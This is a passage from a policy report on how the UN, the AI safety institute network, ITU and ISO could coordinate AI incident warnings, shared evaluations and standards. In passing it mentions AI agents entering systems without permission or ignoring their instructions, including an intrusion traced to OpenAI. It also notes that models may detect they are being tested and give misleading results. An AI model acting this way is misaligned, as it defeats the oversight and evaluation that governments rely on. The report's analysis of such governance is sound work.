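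The UN's advantage is that it reaches far more countries than the OECD, which has 38 members. Many countries outside the OECD have no AI regulator that another government could call. ITU already helps governments set up national teams for computer security incidents, and those teams could also receive warnings about AI agents. The UN could run the contact list, translate the OECD's definitions into more languages and train the people who receive the warnings. National authorities and security teams would have to handle the incidents.

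### Shared evaluation methods

Two laboratories can test the same model for the same danger and get different results. To test whether an AI agent will enter a computer system without permission, for example, they have to agree on the tasks, the tools the agent may use, how many attempts it gets and what counts as an intrusion. They then have to run the test separately, compare their results, find out why they differ and revise the method. A government can rely on a test done in another country only after the laboratories have done this work.

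The international network of AI safety institutes has coordinated practical safety measures without a treaty since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a model from Meta and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and then AI agents. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and continued the technical work.

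This record makes the network far better suited to the work than the Office. The network's members employ engineers, and some have agreements that let them examine models before release.

But China is not a member of the network, a problem that a UN role might ease. At ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and resources. If the two groups develop separate tests, a company could choose whichever one makes its model look safer. The American and Chinese governments expect to exchange testing methods directly, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so they may solve part of this problem without the UN. ITU could give the rest of the world access to the results. One of its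 study groups already works on AI benchmarks and held a workshop on testing at the same summit.

American policy has also made the network's access to models less certain. Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency the lead on early access. The parent body of the American testing centre has only a consultative role, and Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the two arrangements would connect. Without early access, an institute can still help write a test but cannot run it on a new model before release.

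Secrecy is the hardest problem for a universal body. Developers can train a model on published test questions, which raises its score without making it safer, so evaluators keep some questions private. Tests for biological or cyber dangers may themselves contain harmful information. Such material is difficult to keep secret in an organisation where 193 governments expect equal treatment. The network can limit it to a few institutes, but other countries then have to trust results they cannot repeat.

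Even a well-designed test may give misleading results if a model detects that it is being tested. Several participants in the July discussion wanted evaluators to collect more data from real use and to assess systems continuously, since models change after release. That would require companies to share operating records for months or years, which they have been reluctant to do.

The UN is better suited to testing in places and languages the main institutes neglect. The test sets in local languages that the Panel suggested in November would contain fewer secrets. Kenya was the network's only African founding member, so a UN programme would add to the network's work by training evaluators elsewhere in Africa.

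### Technical standards through ITU and ISO

A technical standard turns a general aim into instructions that a company can follow and an auditor can check. ITU, a UN agency, writes standards with the participation of governments and companies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is independent of the UN, and its members are national standards bodies, one per country. It develops AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These standards are voluntary unless a government or a contract requires them.

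A standard begins with a proposal and a group of experts willing to draft it. They circulate a text, collect comments from members, revise it and hold a vote. An ISO standard needs approval from two-thirds of the members taking an active part, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. It usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ITU can approve a purely technical text faster, but its experts still need time to write it.

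ISO and the IEC already have a relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible for it and how staff assess risks. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard does not set a minimum reliability for models or a limit on intrusions by agents, so a certified company could still have a dangerous model.

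The lack of a common technical standard will matter as soon as the auditors under the White House Accord begin work, because each auditor may end up checking a company against rules the company wrote for itself. ISO and the IEC could write standards for testing and internal controls, but probably not before 2029 if they started now and took the usual time.

ITU has a better claim to a role where AI systems use communications networks. For example, it could develop a way for websites to recognise AI agents and identify the companies responsible for them. That might have helped Services Australia detect the intrusion on its own and trace it to OpenAI. An agent that ignores its instructions might also fail to identify itself, so the identification would have to come from the network or the developer's systems.

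Standards bodies have weaknesses that diplomats tend to underestimate. Companies pay for most of the experts who attend, so large firms strongly influence the text. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping ITU's standards for facial recognition, which worried human rights groups because developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. The American and Chinese governments could also back different standards for AI agents, a possibility raised in the July discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues. European standards organisations approved the first of their standards to support the EU's AI Act only in 2026, three years after the European Commission asked for them.

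The General Assembly has little to add to the drafting of standards. Governments could help more by paying for experts from poorer countries to take part, and by asking ITU and ISO not to write two standards on the same subject.

### Should the Dialogue take on this work?

The most detailed plan for a larger UN role came from New York University's Center on International Cooperation six months before the Geneva session. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed that governments use the first two Dialogues to develop a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. Two bear directly on safety:

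- a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, with shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency requirements
- a Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism, with a minimum standard for documentation and templates that help countries recognise each other's procedures.

The others cover information integrity, access to computing power and data, AI in public administration, and how international institutions should divide their work.

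The plan would take 24 months, with six months of consultation to settle the structure, a year of expert discussions to provide the content, and six months of negotiations to turn that content into a text for the General Assembly. A small secretariat would run the process and leave scientific work to the Panel. The plan would depend on donors and existing staff.

The paper realistically leaves the writing of standards to ITU, ISO and the IEC, with the UN comparing national rules and making sure every country can take part. It also recognises that private companies hold the information about models and that the evaluation framework needs their cooperation. Norway paid for the paper, which shows that at least one government was interested in the idea.

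The timetable already looks too optimistic. Camelli and de Mooij wanted the Geneva meeting to confirm the six annexes, but the co-chairs' summary lists only four broad areas of convergence. If the timetable started when the paper was published in January 2026, the final text would be ready in January 2028, some months after governments begin reviewing the Compact. Camelli and de Mooij also describe the Panel as defining evaluation protocols and recommending benchmarks, which goes beyond its role of assessing evidence without prescribing policy. The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a roadmap, and its 2027 co-chairs are required only to seek common understandings.

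Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue's lack of enforcement powers. This is a strong objection to mandatory disclosure through the Dialogue, but a weaker one to a contact list or a common form, which people can use voluntarily.

Sceptics can also point to speed and expertise. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, while a company may release several models in that time. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular issues, such as how to respond when a downloadable model causes an incident. The two governments have since agreed on their own channel, which partly meets that condition. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate institutions that already do the work. The Center on International Cooperation itself acknowledges that universal membership makes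 the UN legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on more than the least willing members will accept.

Companies will evidently take part in UN work on some subjects. In July 2026 ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which could bring these businesses new customers. Asking the companies for test results or records of an agent's mistakes would be a much greater request, and they already have to deal with national governments that can require them to hand over such information.

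Some governments would prefer the UN to concentrate on access and capacity. They can argue that the UN has experience in development, that poorer countries get little from debates about models they cannot build, and that the safety institutes will do the technical work better. The last point is right, but a country that begins using foreign AI agents in its hospitals and tax offices needs people who can test them and respond when something goes wrong. Training those people is capacity-building, so the UN can support safety without taking money or attention away from development.

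The co-chairs could try this on a small scale before the New York session. Each government that wanted to take part would name an office to answer warnings about AI incidents at any hour. The Office would publish the list by 3 May 2027, send test messages without notice and report how many received a reply. The UN already sends test messages to the contacts in its directory for cyber incidents. The trial would satisfy all four parts of the test for an operational commitment. Companies would still choose whether to send warnings, unless their own governments required them to.
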